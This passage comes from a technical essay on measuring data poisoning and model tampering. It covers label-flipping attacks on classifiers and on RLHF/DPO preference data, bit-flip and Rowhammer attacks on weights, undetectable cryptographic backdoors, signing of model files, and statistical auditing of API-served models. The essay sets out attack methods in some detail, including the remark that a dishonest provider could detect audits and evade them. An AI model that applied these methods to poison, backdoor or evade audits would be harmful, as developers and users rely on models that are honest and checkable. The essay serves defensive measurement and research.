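Xiao and colleagues also measured what share of labels had to be flipped to reduce a classifier to guessing, which on their balanced test sets means an error of 50%. They used ten real datasets with 200 training examples each. Classifiers with a straight boundary reached this error when between 37% and 47% of labels were flipped at random, or between 17% and 44% with optimised flips. For flexible boundaries, the ranges were 7% to 42% for random flips and 2% to 22% for optimised ones. On one dataset of DNA sequences, however, the straight-boundary classifier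 reached 50% error with slightly fewer random flips than optimised ones, which is possible because the attack only approximates the worst case.

These results are also a reason not to compare flip rates between training sets of different sizes. For the most fragile flexible classifier, the optimised attack needed to flip 1.4% of the labels with 100 training examples, 2.2% with 200 and 3.9% with 300. The required percentage stayed roughly constant for classifiers with straight boundaries.

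Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018) used a more direct method in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*. Their attacker tries flipping each label in turn, retrains the classifier each time, keeps the flip that does the most harm, and repeats the search on the remaining labels. Choosing 20 flips among 100 examples this way means training the classifier 1,810 times, which is feasible only because the classifier is small. With 20% of the labels flipped, the average error rose by a factor of 2.8 on breast cancer data, 4.5 on spam and 6.0 on images of the handwritten digits 1 and 7.

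This was a white-box attack, which Paudice and colleagues concede is unrealistic. A real spammer who falsely reports messages would probably do less harm at the same flip rate.

The defence in the same paper complicates the count further because it also changes labels. For each training example, it finds the most similar examples and, if enough of them agree on a label, gives the example that label. It corrects many of the flips far from the boundary, because their labels differ from those of their neighbours. At a flip rate of 20%, it brought the error back close to its original level on the breast cancer and spam data, and left a very slight loss on the digits. But it also changes some genuine labels, which slightly worsens a classifier that has not been attacked. A count of every label that differs from the original would not distinguish these mistakes from the attacker's flips, while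 a count of only unauthorised changes would leave them out, even though they may affect the model in the same way.

Researchers also disagree about whether damage of this kind belongs under integrity. *A Survey on Poisoning Attacks Against Supervised Machine Learning* (2022) classes the attack by Paudice and colleagues as both an integrity attack and indiscriminate, meaning it raises errors in general. NIST's taxonomy would normally put indiscriminate poisoning under availability.

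### Deep networks and massive random noise

The experiments so far used small training sets and simple classifiers. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, trained neural networks with many layers on much larger image collections, and found that they could tolerate wrong labels in quantities that would seem fatal. They kept a fixed set of correctly labelled images and added copies with labels drawn at random:

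- On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a network reached 91% accuracy with 100 random labels for every reliable one.
- On CIFAR-10, small photographs in ten classes, a network reached 85% with ten random labels for every reliable one.
- On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, a network put the right answer among its five best guesses 70% of the time with five random labels for every reliable one.

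About 89% of the labels in the MNIST experiment were wrong, allowing for random labels that were right by chance. This flip rate is far above the spam filter's limit of 1/2.

The reason is that MNIST has ten classes. Suppose a share *q* of the labels is replaced with labels drawn uniformly at random from *K* classes, and let *p* now be the true chance of a given class for some image. That class then appears as the label with probability (1 − *q*)*p* + *q*/*K*. Every class gains the same amount, *q*/*K*, so the most likely class remains the most likely for any *q* below 1. With ten classes, the wrong labels are spread over nine alternatives, so the right label can remain the most common with just over a tenth of the total.

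Rolnick and colleagues tested this on MNIST with 20 noisy labels for each reliable one, skewing the noisy labels more and more towards particular wrong classes. Accuracy stayed close to its level under evenly spread noise until the most common wrong label was almost as frequent as the right one. So accuracy depended much more on how far the right label outnumbered the most common wrong one than on the number of wrong labels.

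The effect also depended on which images had the wrong labels, a difference that a count of wrong labels does not capture. In tests on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell only about half as much when the mislabelled images were photographs from a different collection as when they came from CIFAR-10 itself. When the mislabelled images were random pixels, accuracy did not fall appreciably, however many there were.

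These results are weaker evidence about attacks than they first appear. Rolnick and colleagues added wrong labels without removing right ones, whereas a flip does both, and they found that losing correct examples does more harm than gaining incorrect ones. Their networks also needed more reliable labels as the noise grew. Reaching 90% on MNIST took about 2,000 reliable labels with ten noisy labels for each, and about 10,000 with 50 for each. Most importantly, the wrong labels could depend on an image's class but not on the image itself, and the paper explicitly assumes that nobody chose them to do harm, so the robustness in its title is to random noise.

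### Guarantees against any choice of flips

A certified bound gives the number of label flips a prediction will withstand, whichever labels the attacker picks. Experiments with particular attacks cannot give this guarantee, because a better attack may exist.

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) obtains such a bound by voting. The method sorts the training examples by their features and divides them into *k* groups. A separate classifier learns from the labels in each group, and all *k* classifiers vote on every new input. Because the sorting ignores labels, flipping a label cannot move its example to another group, so the flip affects only one classifier and changes at most one vote on each input.

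Suppose eleven spam filters vote 8 to 3 to reject a message. One changed vote makes it 7 to 4, a second makes it 6 to 5, and a third reverses the result, so the verdict is certain to withstand two flips. Each changed vote narrows the gap between the winner and the runner-up by two, so a prediction can withstand half the gap, rounded down, with a small adjustment for ties. Even a unanimous vote among *k* filters is guaranteed to withstand no more than *k*/2 flips.

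More groups thus permit larger guarantees, but leave each classifier fewer labels to learn from. Levine and Feizi reduce this trade-off by letting every classifier use features learned from all the images without their labels, which is safe only if the attacker cannot change the images. The median guarantee is the largest number of flips for which at least half of all test images are certain to be classified correctly. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, 50 groups gave an accuracy of 90.9% and a median guarantee of 25 flips. With 1,000 groups, accuracy was 89.0% and the median guarantee was 392 flips, or 0.8% of the labels.

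Those percentages are small, but the guarantee was much larger on the easier task of telling 1s from 7s. A specialised version of the method classified 95.5% of test images correctly and guaranteed every one of those answers against 5,952 flips among 13,007 labels, a rate of 46%. Paudice and colleagues used the same pair of digits, and multiplied the error of a classifier trained on 100 examples by six by flipping 20% of the labels.

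The person running the model can compute the guarantee from the labels they have, even if some were altered. If a prediction can withstand 50 flips and the labels differ from the originals in no more than 50 places, the original labels would have produced the same prediction. The flip rate matters here because the guarantee is useful only with some limit on how many labels the attacker could have changed.

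Levine and Feizi assume the worst case, in which one flip in a classifier's group is enough to change its vote. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) instead calculate how many flips it would take to switch each classifier to each other class, then find the smallest total number of flips that changes the overall result. If each of the eleven spam filters took four flips to turn, reversing the vote would take twelve, so the verdict would hold against up to eleven flips instead of two.

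With more than two classes, the attacker could cause many different results, and the number of combinations grows exponentially. Mohgaonkar and colleagues proved that it is enough to find, for each rival class, the fewest label changes that put it ahead of the original winner. If those changes put a third class on top, that class needs no more changes to overtake the winner than the rival did. A computer can solve this simpler problem quickly.

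Counting the flips needed is harder for a single classifier, because each flip changes the training. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) gave an exact method for very wide neural networks, which behave like a simpler and better-understood type of model. Mohgaonkar and colleagues report that the method was practical only for a few hundred training examples, and they found that strong regularisation makes the calculation much easier. With two classes, each training example's label then raises or lowers a given input's score by a fixed amount, which depends on how the network relates that example to the input. The attacker's best strategy is to flip the labels that support the current answer, starting with the strongest, until the total changes sign.

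With this method, a single model on CIFAR-10 kept some certified accuracy up to 1,000 flips, or 2% of the labels, whereas Levine and Feizi's method could not guarantee any prediction beyond 500. In one CIFAR-10 setting, increasing the number of groups from ten to 1,000 lowered the median guarantee from 219 flips to 173. Both medians are below the 392 that Levine and Feizi reported, though the underlying classifiers differed and Mohgaonkar and colleagues took the median only over correctly classified images. Their guarantees for wide networks are exact only in the limit of infinite width, and approximate for any real network.

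A voting scheme designed for another threat may offer no protection against label flips. *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ₀ Adversarial Attacks* (2023) describes a scheme that divides the features, rather than the examples, among the classifiers. Every classifier is therefore trained on every label, and in the worst case a single flip changes all the votes.

### Flipped preferences in language models

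Language models also learn from labels that an attacker could flip. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a label records which answer a person preferred. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) writes this label as +1 or −1, and a flip reverses the sign. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to predict the preferences, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the labelled pairs.

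An attacker can concentrate the flips on one topic. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) describes an attack that reverses some or all of the preference pairs on a chosen topic, so that the reward model learns the wrong preferences for it. If the topic accounts for 1% of the data and the attacker reverses every pair on it, the flip rate is 1% overall but 100% on that topic.

Research on flipping preference labels is recent. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (March 2025) studied attacks that add preference data and left flipping a limited share of the labels to future work. Fourteen months later, *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) proved that, in a simplified form of DPO, each flip has a constant effect on the direction of training.

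To prove this, let *m* be the margin by which the current model scores the first answer above the second, and let σ(*m*) be the probability it gives to a person preferring the first. In the simplified (log-linear) model, *m* changes with the parameters at a fixed rate **v**, which depends on how the two answers' features differ. The gradient of the training loss is −σ(−*m*)**v** if the label marks the first answer as preferred and σ(*m*)**v** if it marks the second. A flip therefore changes the gradient by (σ(*m*) + σ(−*m*))**v**. The two probabilities sum to 1, so the change is exactly **v**, whatever the model has learned so far.

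Each **v** has a size and a direction, and the effects of several flips add up as vectors. A hundred flips can move the model a long way if their vectors point the same way, but may largely cancel out if they point in different directions. This explains why the number of flips predicts so little, and it suggests that the length of the combined vector is a better measure. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) builds defences on the same property, because a developer can calculate how much each flip could matter before training begins, without knowing the attacker's plan.

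For more general models, the effect of a flip usually depends on the current parameters, so the developer would have to recalculate it as they change. Preferences also have no independent right answer, so a reversed pair may reflect honest disagreement rather than an attack.

### What to measure alongside the flip rate

A useful report of a label-flipping attack would give the flip rate for each class, and for each topic or region of the data if the attacker may have concentrated on one. It would also give the damage, which is most directly measured by training the model once on the original labels and once on the altered ones, keeping everything else the same, and comparing the false negative and false positive rates on clean test data. For the second attack on the spam filter, the report would list a flip rate of 20% for spam labels and zero for all others, a rise in false negatives from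 15.9% to 22.8%, and a fall in false positives from 15.9% to 10.5%. Where a certified bound is available, the report would also give the share of predictions guaranteed not to change under that many flips.

Tests on clean data can miss an attack on a few particular inputs, so testers should include inputs that an attacker would have reason to target. Attackers may plant a backdoor by changing only the labels. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) addresses this threat by auditing the training labels.

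The share of flipped labels is easier to measure in a laboratory than in a company that suspects an attack. A company with a trustworthy copy of the original labels can restore them. Without a copy, it can ask trusted people to relabel a random sample, but if 1% of labels were flipped, a sample of 300 has about a 5% chance of containing no flips. The relabelers will also disagree with some labels that nobody flipped, and these disagreements are hard to tell from flips.

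An experiment could settle whether the flip rate can be used to measure damage. Researchers would take several datasets and types of model, including large networks and language models trained on preferences, and flip between 1% and 20% of the labels. At each rate they would try five ways of choosing the labels: at random, from one class only, from one topic, by distance from the decision boundary, and by an attack optimised for that model. They would then fit a rule that predicts the rise in errors from the flip rate, using only some of these strategies, and test it on the others. For comparison, they would do the same with flip rates broken down by class and with a measure that weights each flip by its influence on training.

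The plain flip rate would be a fair measure of integrity on the behaviour account if it predicted the damage about as closely as repeated training runs agree with each other. The results of Xiao and colleagues make that very unlikely for small classifiers. Whether it holds for large networks is harder to guess, because Rolnick and colleagues tested them only with noise that no attacker had chosen.

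## Parameter tampering: whether integrity belongs to the stored model or to its behaviour

The other measure of integrity that Ramirez and colleagues propose is the share of a model's parameters that an attack affects. An attacker can change parameters in the model file or in the copy held in memory. Under the protection account, any unauthorised change to them is a loss of integrity. Engineers can detect changes to files easily and reliably.

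### Hashes and signatures for model files

A cryptographic hash of a model file is a short fingerprint that reveals any change to the file. The widely used SHA-256 produces a 256-bit hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same one. But a hash is of little use to someone who downloads it from the same website as the model, because an attacker who replaced the model could replace the hash too.

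Digital signatures solve this problem. The publisher keeps one key private and gives out a matching public key. Only someone with the private key can sign a document, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, applies this to models in roughly four steps:

1. The publisher hashes every file that belongs to the model, including the weights and configuration files. For very large files, it can hash portions separately to save time.
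2. The publisher lists the hashes in a manifest and signs it.
3. The user checks the signature and decides whether to trust the person or company that signed.
4. The user hashes the files on their own disk and compares the results with the manifest. If any hash differs, the check fails.

A single signature over the whole list also stops an attacker from combining genuine weights with a genuine configuration file from another release.

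If the check succeeds and nobody has stolen the private key, the files contain exactly the bytes that the signer approved, but the model may still be bad. CoSAI acknowledges that signing does not guarantee performance, fairness or robustness, yet it claims that signing makes publishers "immune to claims of negligence or liability". That is hard to accept, because if a company signs a model that it trained carelessly, the signature is evidence of who was responsible.

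An insider could alter a model after training but before publication, so CoSAI recommends signing it as early as possible and again when it is published. Users should verify the files just before loading them into memory. This check does not detect later changes to the weights.

Signing tools became more widely available in 2025. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all the models it publishes in its catalogue since March 2025. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) developed a tool within the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) that signs models of any size or format, and announced it that April in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*. Two months later, Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) made the signature format a standard in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. Publishers can use the format with their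 existing keys or certificates, or with Sigstore, a service for signing under an online identity.

OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype on Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets. Kaggle signs each model automatically during upload, using the uploader's identity, and records the signature in a log. If someone altered the model between training and upload, Kaggle would sign the altered version. CoSAI argues that signing "completely" eliminates the risk of a malicious distributor changing a model. That holds if the publisher signs the model before handing it over, but in the Kaggle design the distributor signs it, so users still have to trust the distributor.

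Signatures protect only the people who check them, and neither OpenSSF nor Maruseac and colleagues give figures for how many users do.

### How much one bit can matter

Computers store each weight as a row of binary digits, and the effect of changing one digit depends on its position. In the usual 8-bit format for whole numbers, the first digit is worth −128 and the others are worth 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The number 5 is 00000101. Flipping the last digit changes it to 4, while flipping the first changes it to 10000101, which is −128 + 5, or −123.

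The range is far greater for the 32-bit format that many programs use for fractions. It has one bit for the sign, eight for an exponent and 23 for the mantissa, which holds the number's finer digits. The exponent field stores the power of two plus 127, so a weight of 0.5, which is 2⁻¹, has an exponent field of 126. Flipping that field's top bit adds 128, making the field 254 and the weight 2¹²⁷, or about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Flipping the lowest bit of the mantissa changes 0.5 by only about 0.00000006.

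Suppose the spam filter stores its only parameter, the threshold, as an 8-bit integer in steps of 0.025. If an attacker flips the last bit, the threshold moves from 0 to 0.025 and the false negative rate rises from 15.9% to 16.5%. Flipping the first bit instead moves the threshold to −3.2, and the filter rejects 98.6% of legitimate mail.

Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *Bit-Flip Attack*, measured how few of the bits in a model's weights an attacker has to flip to ruin its accuracy. They tested four image classifiers with 8-bit weights on ImageNet and counted the flips needed to bring accuracy below 0.2%. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so random guessing would score 0.1%.

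| Model | Number of weights | Accuracy before | Bits flipped (median of five trials) | Share of weights changed, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 61.1 million | 56.1% | 17 | 1 in 3.6 million |
| ResNet-18 | 11.7 million | 69.5% | 13 | 1 in 900,000 |
| ResNet-34 | 21.8 million | 73.1% | 11 | 1 in 2.0 million |
| ResNet-50 | 25.6 million | 75.8% | 11 | 1 in 2.3 million |

These were white-box attacks, so the attacker could choose the most damaging bits. When Rakin and colleagues instead flipped 100 bits of ResNet-18 at random, nearly eight times as many as in the targeted attack, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

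The experiments by Rakin and colleagues were simulations. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, changed bits in the physical memory of an NVIDIA A6000 graphics processor. They used Rowhammer, in which repeatedly accessing some memory cells disturbs the charge in nearby ones. In their scenario, the attacker and victim are separate customers sharing one processor. The five ImageNet classifiers they attacked stored weights in a 16-bit format, where flipping the top exponent bit turns 0.5 into 32,768.

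| Single bit flipped | Average accuracy before | Average accuracy after | ResNet-50 before | ResNet-50 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top bit of the exponent | 71.26% | 0.08% | 80.26% | 0.08% |
| A bit of the mantissa | 71.26% | 71.24% | 80.26% | 80.24% |

Lin and colleagues made 50 attempts on each model, flipping a bit in a different weight each time, and reported the worst result. The table therefore shows how much damage one flip can do, and a typical flip does less. Still, when they flipped the exponent bit, eight attempts were enough on average to remove more than 99% of a model's accuracy.

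A signature check would not have detected this attack, because the file on disk never changed. Restarting the program would reload the correct weights, and hashing the file afterwards would reveal nothing wrong. The model has clearly lost integrity under the protection account, but that account's best tool does not detect the loss. The operator would also need to check the loaded weights, for instance by computing their checksums at intervals.

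Lin and colleagues ran their attack with the memory's error correction switched off. They judged that switching it on would be an effective defence but would slow machine learning programs by 3% to 10%. The following year, *GPUThor* (2026) reported attacks on graphics processors that flip up to 23,500 times as many bits as earlier ones, and concluded that error correction is not a secure defence.

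### Changing nearly every weight

Quantisation stores a model's weights in a less precise format to save memory and computing time. Rakin and colleagues set a step size for each layer based on its largest weight, then rounded each weight to the nearest multiple of that step. If the largest weight is 1.27, the step is 0.01, and a weight of 0.3141 becomes 0.31.

This changes almost every weight, but each by at most half a step. Accuracy fell by 0.17 to 0.42 percentage points across the four ImageNet classifiers.

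Ranking these cases by the share of parameters changed therefore puts them in the wrong order. The share is close to 100% for quantisation, which made little difference, and about 0.0001% for the 13 flips that ruined ResNet-18. Weighting each change by its size, as some measures of distance between model versions do, would help with the exponent bits but would not fully solve the problem, because the location of a change also matters. When Rakin and colleagues confined 20 flips to the first layer of the classifier VGG16, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 10%, no better than guessing. With 20 flips in the last layer, its accuracy was 85%.

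The share of altered weights is not much more useful under the protection account, because comparing hashes shows whether the model has changed, and the owner's records show who had permission to change it. It should therefore be dropped as a measure of lost integrity, though it might help an investigator work out what happened. A handful of altered weights suggests a memory fault or a bit-flip attack, while changes throughout the model suggest retraining or quantisation.

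### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Small changes to a model's weights can ruin it while large ones do no harm, which is a reason to test the model's behaviour. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives a strong reason not to rely on such tests alone.

Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company delivers a model that performs well on the bank's test data. It also keeps a secret key that lets it alter any application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves the loan. They call such a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the model from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient in this sense if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power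 of the size of the problem.

Their first construction hides the backdoor with a digital signature. The dishonest trainer adds a signature check alongside the original classifier. The check treats one part of each input as a message and another as a possible signature on it, and overrides the classifier's answer if the signature is valid. Only the key's owner can produce valid signatures, so nobody else can feasibly find even one input on which the original and backdoored models disagree. The backdoor wouldn't change the model's accuracy or AUC on the bank's test data. Seeing other people's altered applications wouldn't help anyone create a new one, because each signature works only for its own message.

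Like much of modern cryptography, the proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. A weakness of the construction is that an engineer who examined the weights might notice the signature check, even if they could not trigger it.

The second construction closes this gap for a narrower class of models, those with one hidden layer of random weights that stay fixed while an algorithm trains the next layer. The dishonest trainer uses the agreed algorithm and data, but replaces the random weights with numbers that only look random and contain a secret pattern. Distinguishing these numbers from random ones, even with access to the weights and the training data, would require solving problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe to be intractable. Unlike the first backdoor, this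 one is easy to copy, because the trigger adds the same values to every input and anyone who sees an input before and after the change can work them out.

These results show that such backdoors are possible, but not that any model in use has one, or that backdoors planted by poisoning are undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues think poisoning would probably leave traces. Developers normally train all the layers of a large network, and nobody has shown that the second kind of backdoor would survive this. The first kind can survive further training, because a dishonest trainer can rebuild any network so that the usual training method leaves it unchanged.

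A user may also be able to disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues show that averaging a model's answers over many copies of an input, each with a little noise added, removes the effect of small triggers. But the user has to know roughly how large the trigger is, and adding too much noise makes the model less accurate.

The result undermines behavioural tests, but hashing does not solve the problem either, because the dishonest company would sign its backdoored model and the bank's check would succeed. The bank lacks evidence about how the model was trained. The company could provide a mathematical proof that it ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data, using random numbers that the bank could trust. Producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. The proof also helps less if the bank hired the company for its expertise and has no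 agreed algorithm to check against.

### When there is no file to hash

Many users of large language models send prompts to a company's servers through an application programming interface (API) and receive text, but have no access to the model file. The company may have quantised or fine-tuned the model, or substituted a cheaper one. Users cannot check by hashing the file, so their evidence comes almost entirely from the model's behaviour.

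Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a two-sample problem, in which a statistician has two sets of observations and asks whether they came from the same distribution. An auditor sends the same prompts to the API and to a trusted copy of the model. The answers will differ even if the API is faithful, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. The auditor therefore measures how similar the answers are, by counting the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token (a word or part of one). The test statistic is

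*D* = *S*(trusted, trusted) + *S*(API, API) − 2*S*(trusted, API),

where each *S* is the average similarity between answers from the two sources in brackets. Suppose two trusted answers match in 20 positions on average, two API answers in 24, and one of each in 18. Then *D* is 20 + 24 − 36, or 8. If the API served the trusted model, the three averages would be equal apart from chance, and *D* would be close to 0.

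To see how large *D* could be by chance, the auditor can repeatedly shuffle all the answers into two new groups and recalculate *D*. If fewer than 5% of the shuffled values are as large as the original, the auditor concludes that the models differ. About 5% of faithful APIs would fail this test.

Gao and colleagues first tried the method on models they had altered themselves. With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, it had a median power of 77.4% against quantisation and watermarking, so it usually flagged an altered model. It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It detected fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 examples, even when the examples were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

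Gao and colleagues then audited 31 commercial endpoints, each offering one of four Llama models from Meta, in the summer of 2024. Eleven failed, meaning that their answers differed from those of both the full-precision weights and a 16-bit version. The false alarm rate was set low enough that chance should account for fewer than one of these failures. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The answers from one provider's Llama-3 8B differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

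A failed test shows that an API's answers differ from the reference, but not that they are worse. On a set of programming problems, the size of the difference explained only about 39% of the variation in accuracy gaps. Passing is even weaker evidence because two models can differ in ways that this measure of similarity misses, and a few dozen prompts are very unlikely to trigger a backdoor. A dishonest provider might also recognise the audit and send its prompts to the genuine model.

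*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) later applied the equality test to eight model configurations from three "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. It also used a separate method that identifies a model from characteristic features of its answers. Both methods gave evidence that one service's GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini were not the official models. According to the paper, passing the equality test does not certify that a service is faithful. The comparison is also less direct than with Llama. OpenAI does not publish the weights of these two models, so the reference has to be the official API, which users cannot inspect either.

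Equality testing examines behaviour, but like a hash, it checks whether a model is the declared one. Mauri and Damiani would call that authenticity, which they define as the ability to verify that a given model produced an output. They list it separately from integrity. A model can be authentic and still have a backdoor if the reference copy has the same one.

### Which evidence each account needs

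| Change to the model | Hash of the file | Hash of the loaded weights | Accuracy test | Equality test against the signed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone swaps in a backdoored copy after signing | Detects it | Detects it | Probably misses it | Probably misses it |
| A top exponent bit flips in memory | Misses it | Detects it | Often detects it | Often detects it |
| A host quietly quantises the model to 8 bits | Detects it, if the host allows the check | Detects it, if the host allows the check | Probably misses it | Often detects it |
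| The trainer plants a backdoor before signing | Misses it | Misses it | Probably misses it | Misses it |

Under the protection account, the owner needs a signature made at the end of training, a check of the weights in use, and records of who had permission to change them. Under the behaviour account, the tester needs a statement of what the model should do and results on inputs that represent its real use, including hostile ones. Under the error account, the tester also needs separate counts of false negatives and false positives.

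Part of the dispute is over what "integrity" means, and people who write contracts and standards could settle that part by saying which property they mean. A contract might require weights with a particular hash, at 16-bit precision, or it might require a false negative rate below 16% on an agreed set of messages. A quantised filter could fail the first requirement and meet the second, and a backdoored one could meet both. CoSAI's scheme lets a publisher vouch for both properties by signing a statement that the model with a particular hash achieved a particular test score, though users still have to trust whoever ran the test.

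Remote users have difficulty confirming that an answer came from a particular model file. Cryptographers have developed proofs that a particular model produced a particular output, which would give much more certainty than a statistical test. When Gao and colleagues reviewed these proofs, they were far too slow for large models. In one experiment from 2022, proving a single prediction by a small image classifier took 41 minutes. If the proofs became fast enough, a remote user could check a signed model almost as well as someone who has the file. The proof would not reveal a backdoor that the trainer had planted before signing.

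## Breakdown of the decision boundary as a sign of lost availability

Ramirez and colleagues propose measuring availability by looking at the decision boundary, which they call a "clear indicator". They expect the boundary to break down as the share of poisoned samples grows. Cinà writes in *Vulnerability of Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis on poisoning, that indiscriminate attacks of this kind usually make a model much less accurate on any test input.

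The proposal assumes that the decision boundary and accuracy deteriorate together. It also needs a definition of breakdown. Ramirez and colleagues do not give one, though statisticians have had one since the late 1960s.

### The breakdown point

The breakdown point of an estimate is the smallest share of corrupted data that can make it arbitrarily bad. Frank Hampel introduced the idea in his 1968 doctoral thesis. Hampel (2005) recalled in *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather* that he had a way to approximate how slight contamination shifts an estimate, and wanted to indicate how much contamination the approximation could tolerate. Donoho and Huber published a simpler version for finite samples in 1983. Davies and Gather (2007), in *The Breakdown Point*, define it roughly as *k*/*n*, where *n* is the number of observations and *k* is the smallest number of them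 that must be replaced to be able to move the estimate arbitrarily far.

The mean of 100 numbers has a breakdown point of 1%, because a single extreme value can move it by any amount, while the median has a breakdown point of 50%. Fitting a straight line by least squares is as fragile as taking a mean, according to *Outlier-robust neural network training* (2023), but a method that ignores the 20 worst-fitting observations out of 100 takes 21 outliers to break.

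The number of changed values needed to make an estimate break down depends on the dataset. Davies and Gather give a sample of 11 measurements in which the value 1.3 appears five times. Changing one other measurement to 1.3 makes the median absolute deviation, a common measure of spread, drop to zero, which counts as breakdown. If all 11 values were different, breakdown would take five changes.

This definition fits classifiers badly. *Boosting in the presence of outliers* (2015) objects that a huge parameter need not mean bad classification. Doubling every parameter of a linear classifier, including its threshold, leaves the boundary where it was. A classifier can also be useless with moderate parameters. If a mail provider hard-codes its spam filter's threshold to stay between −3 and 3, no attack can move the threshold without limit. Under the definition, the filter would never break down,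 even with the threshold at −3, where it rejects nearly all legitimate mail. Another *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather* (He, 2005) uses a similar trick to argue that statisticians should follow "the spirit, not the letter" of the definition, and suggests that breakdown for a classifier could mean doing no better than a random guess.

*Quantitative robustness of instance ranking problems* (2021) describes a more geometric definition, which Zhao and colleagues proposed in 2018 for classifiers with straight boundaries. Their angular breakdown point is the smallest share of the data that must be changed to turn the boundary by at least 90 degrees. The definition does not cover sideways shifts of the boundary without any turning, which can also do a lot of harm.

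### A limit for every learning algorithm

The breakdown point depends on the learning method, but choosing a better method helps only up to a limit. Kearns and Li proved in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* that no learning algorithm can guarantee an error below *e* if an attacker controls at least *e*/(1 + *e*) of the training examples. For an error of 10%, that share is 1/11, or about 9.1%.

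The proof constructs two situations that produce identical training data. Suppose lottery messages are always spam and personal letters are always legitimate, but the filter has to learn about newsletters and invoices:

- In situation A, newsletters are spam and make up 10% of it. Invoices are legitimate and make up 10% of legitimate mail.
- In situation B, invoices are 10% of spam and newsletters are 10% of legitimate mail.

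In situation A, the attacker replaces one in 11 of the spam examples with an invoice labelled spam, and one in 11 of the legitimate examples with a newsletter labelled legitimate. Every 11 examples labelled spam then contain, on average, nine lottery messages, one newsletter and one invoice. In situation B, the attacker inserts newsletters among the spam and invoices among the legitimate mail. This produces the same mixture, so the data can't be used to tell which situation is real. A filter that delivers newsletters misses 10% of spam in situation A, and one that rejects them blocks 10% of legitimate mail in situation B.

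Collecting more data does not help, because the attacker's share stays the same. Just below the limit, learning is possible but takes many examples. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* proves that the number needed grows at least as fast as *e*/Δ², where Δ is the gap between the attacker's share and the limit, so halving the gap quadruples this lower bound.

Kearns and Li contrast this with random label noise, under which some kinds of rule remain learnable at any noise rate below one half. They also show that if the attacker's share is below *e*/4 and there is enough data, any rule that disagrees with close to the fewest possible examples will very probably have an error below *e*. Finding such a rule, however, may take an impractical amount of computation.

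Solving the formula for the error gives *s*/(1 − *s*), the lowest error that any algorithm can guarantee against a known share *s* of malicious examples. This minimum is 11% at a share of 10%, 25% at 20% and 50% at one third. It rises smoothly, so a sudden collapse at some share must come from the particular learning algorithm.

The floor also gives little information about how the attacker chose which examples to corrupt. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, compare an attacker who can corrupt a random subset of the examples with one who sees the whole dataset and picks the subset. If an efficient algorithm has to work for every distribution of inputs, the second attacker is essentially no more dangerous. If it only has to work for one known distribution, the share of corruption it can tolerate may be smaller by an arbitrarily large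 factor against the second attacker, assuming one-way functions exist. Two experiments with the same poisoned share can therefore differ greatly in difficulty.

### Adding messages to the spam filter

Suppose the provider trains its filter on 100 spam messages and 100 legitimate ones, and sets the threshold midway between the average scores of the two classes. Those averages are +1 and −1, so the threshold starts at 0. This rule is simpler and easier to exploit than the one in earlier examples, which minimised mistakes.

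The attacker adds *m* messages that the filter learns as spam, although their score of −9 is well within the range of legitimate messages. The attacker does not need to control the labels directly. Ramirez and colleagues mention an attack on another kind of filter in which the attacker sent ordinary-looking emails from a blacklisted address, so the system itself labelled them spam.

If the averages of the original messages are exact, the average score of messages labelled spam becomes (100 − 9*m*)/(100 + *m*). The filter's performance on untouched mail is then:

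| Messages added | Share of training data | Threshold | False positives | False negatives | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 84.1% |
| 10 | 4.8% | −0.45 | 29.3% | 7.3% | 81.7% |
| 20 | 9.1% | −0.83 | 43.4% | 3.3% | 76.6% |
| 24 | 10.7% | −0.97 | 48.7% | 2.5% | 74.4% |
| 26 | 11.5% | −1.03, with the sides swapped | 48.7% | 97.9% | 26.7% |

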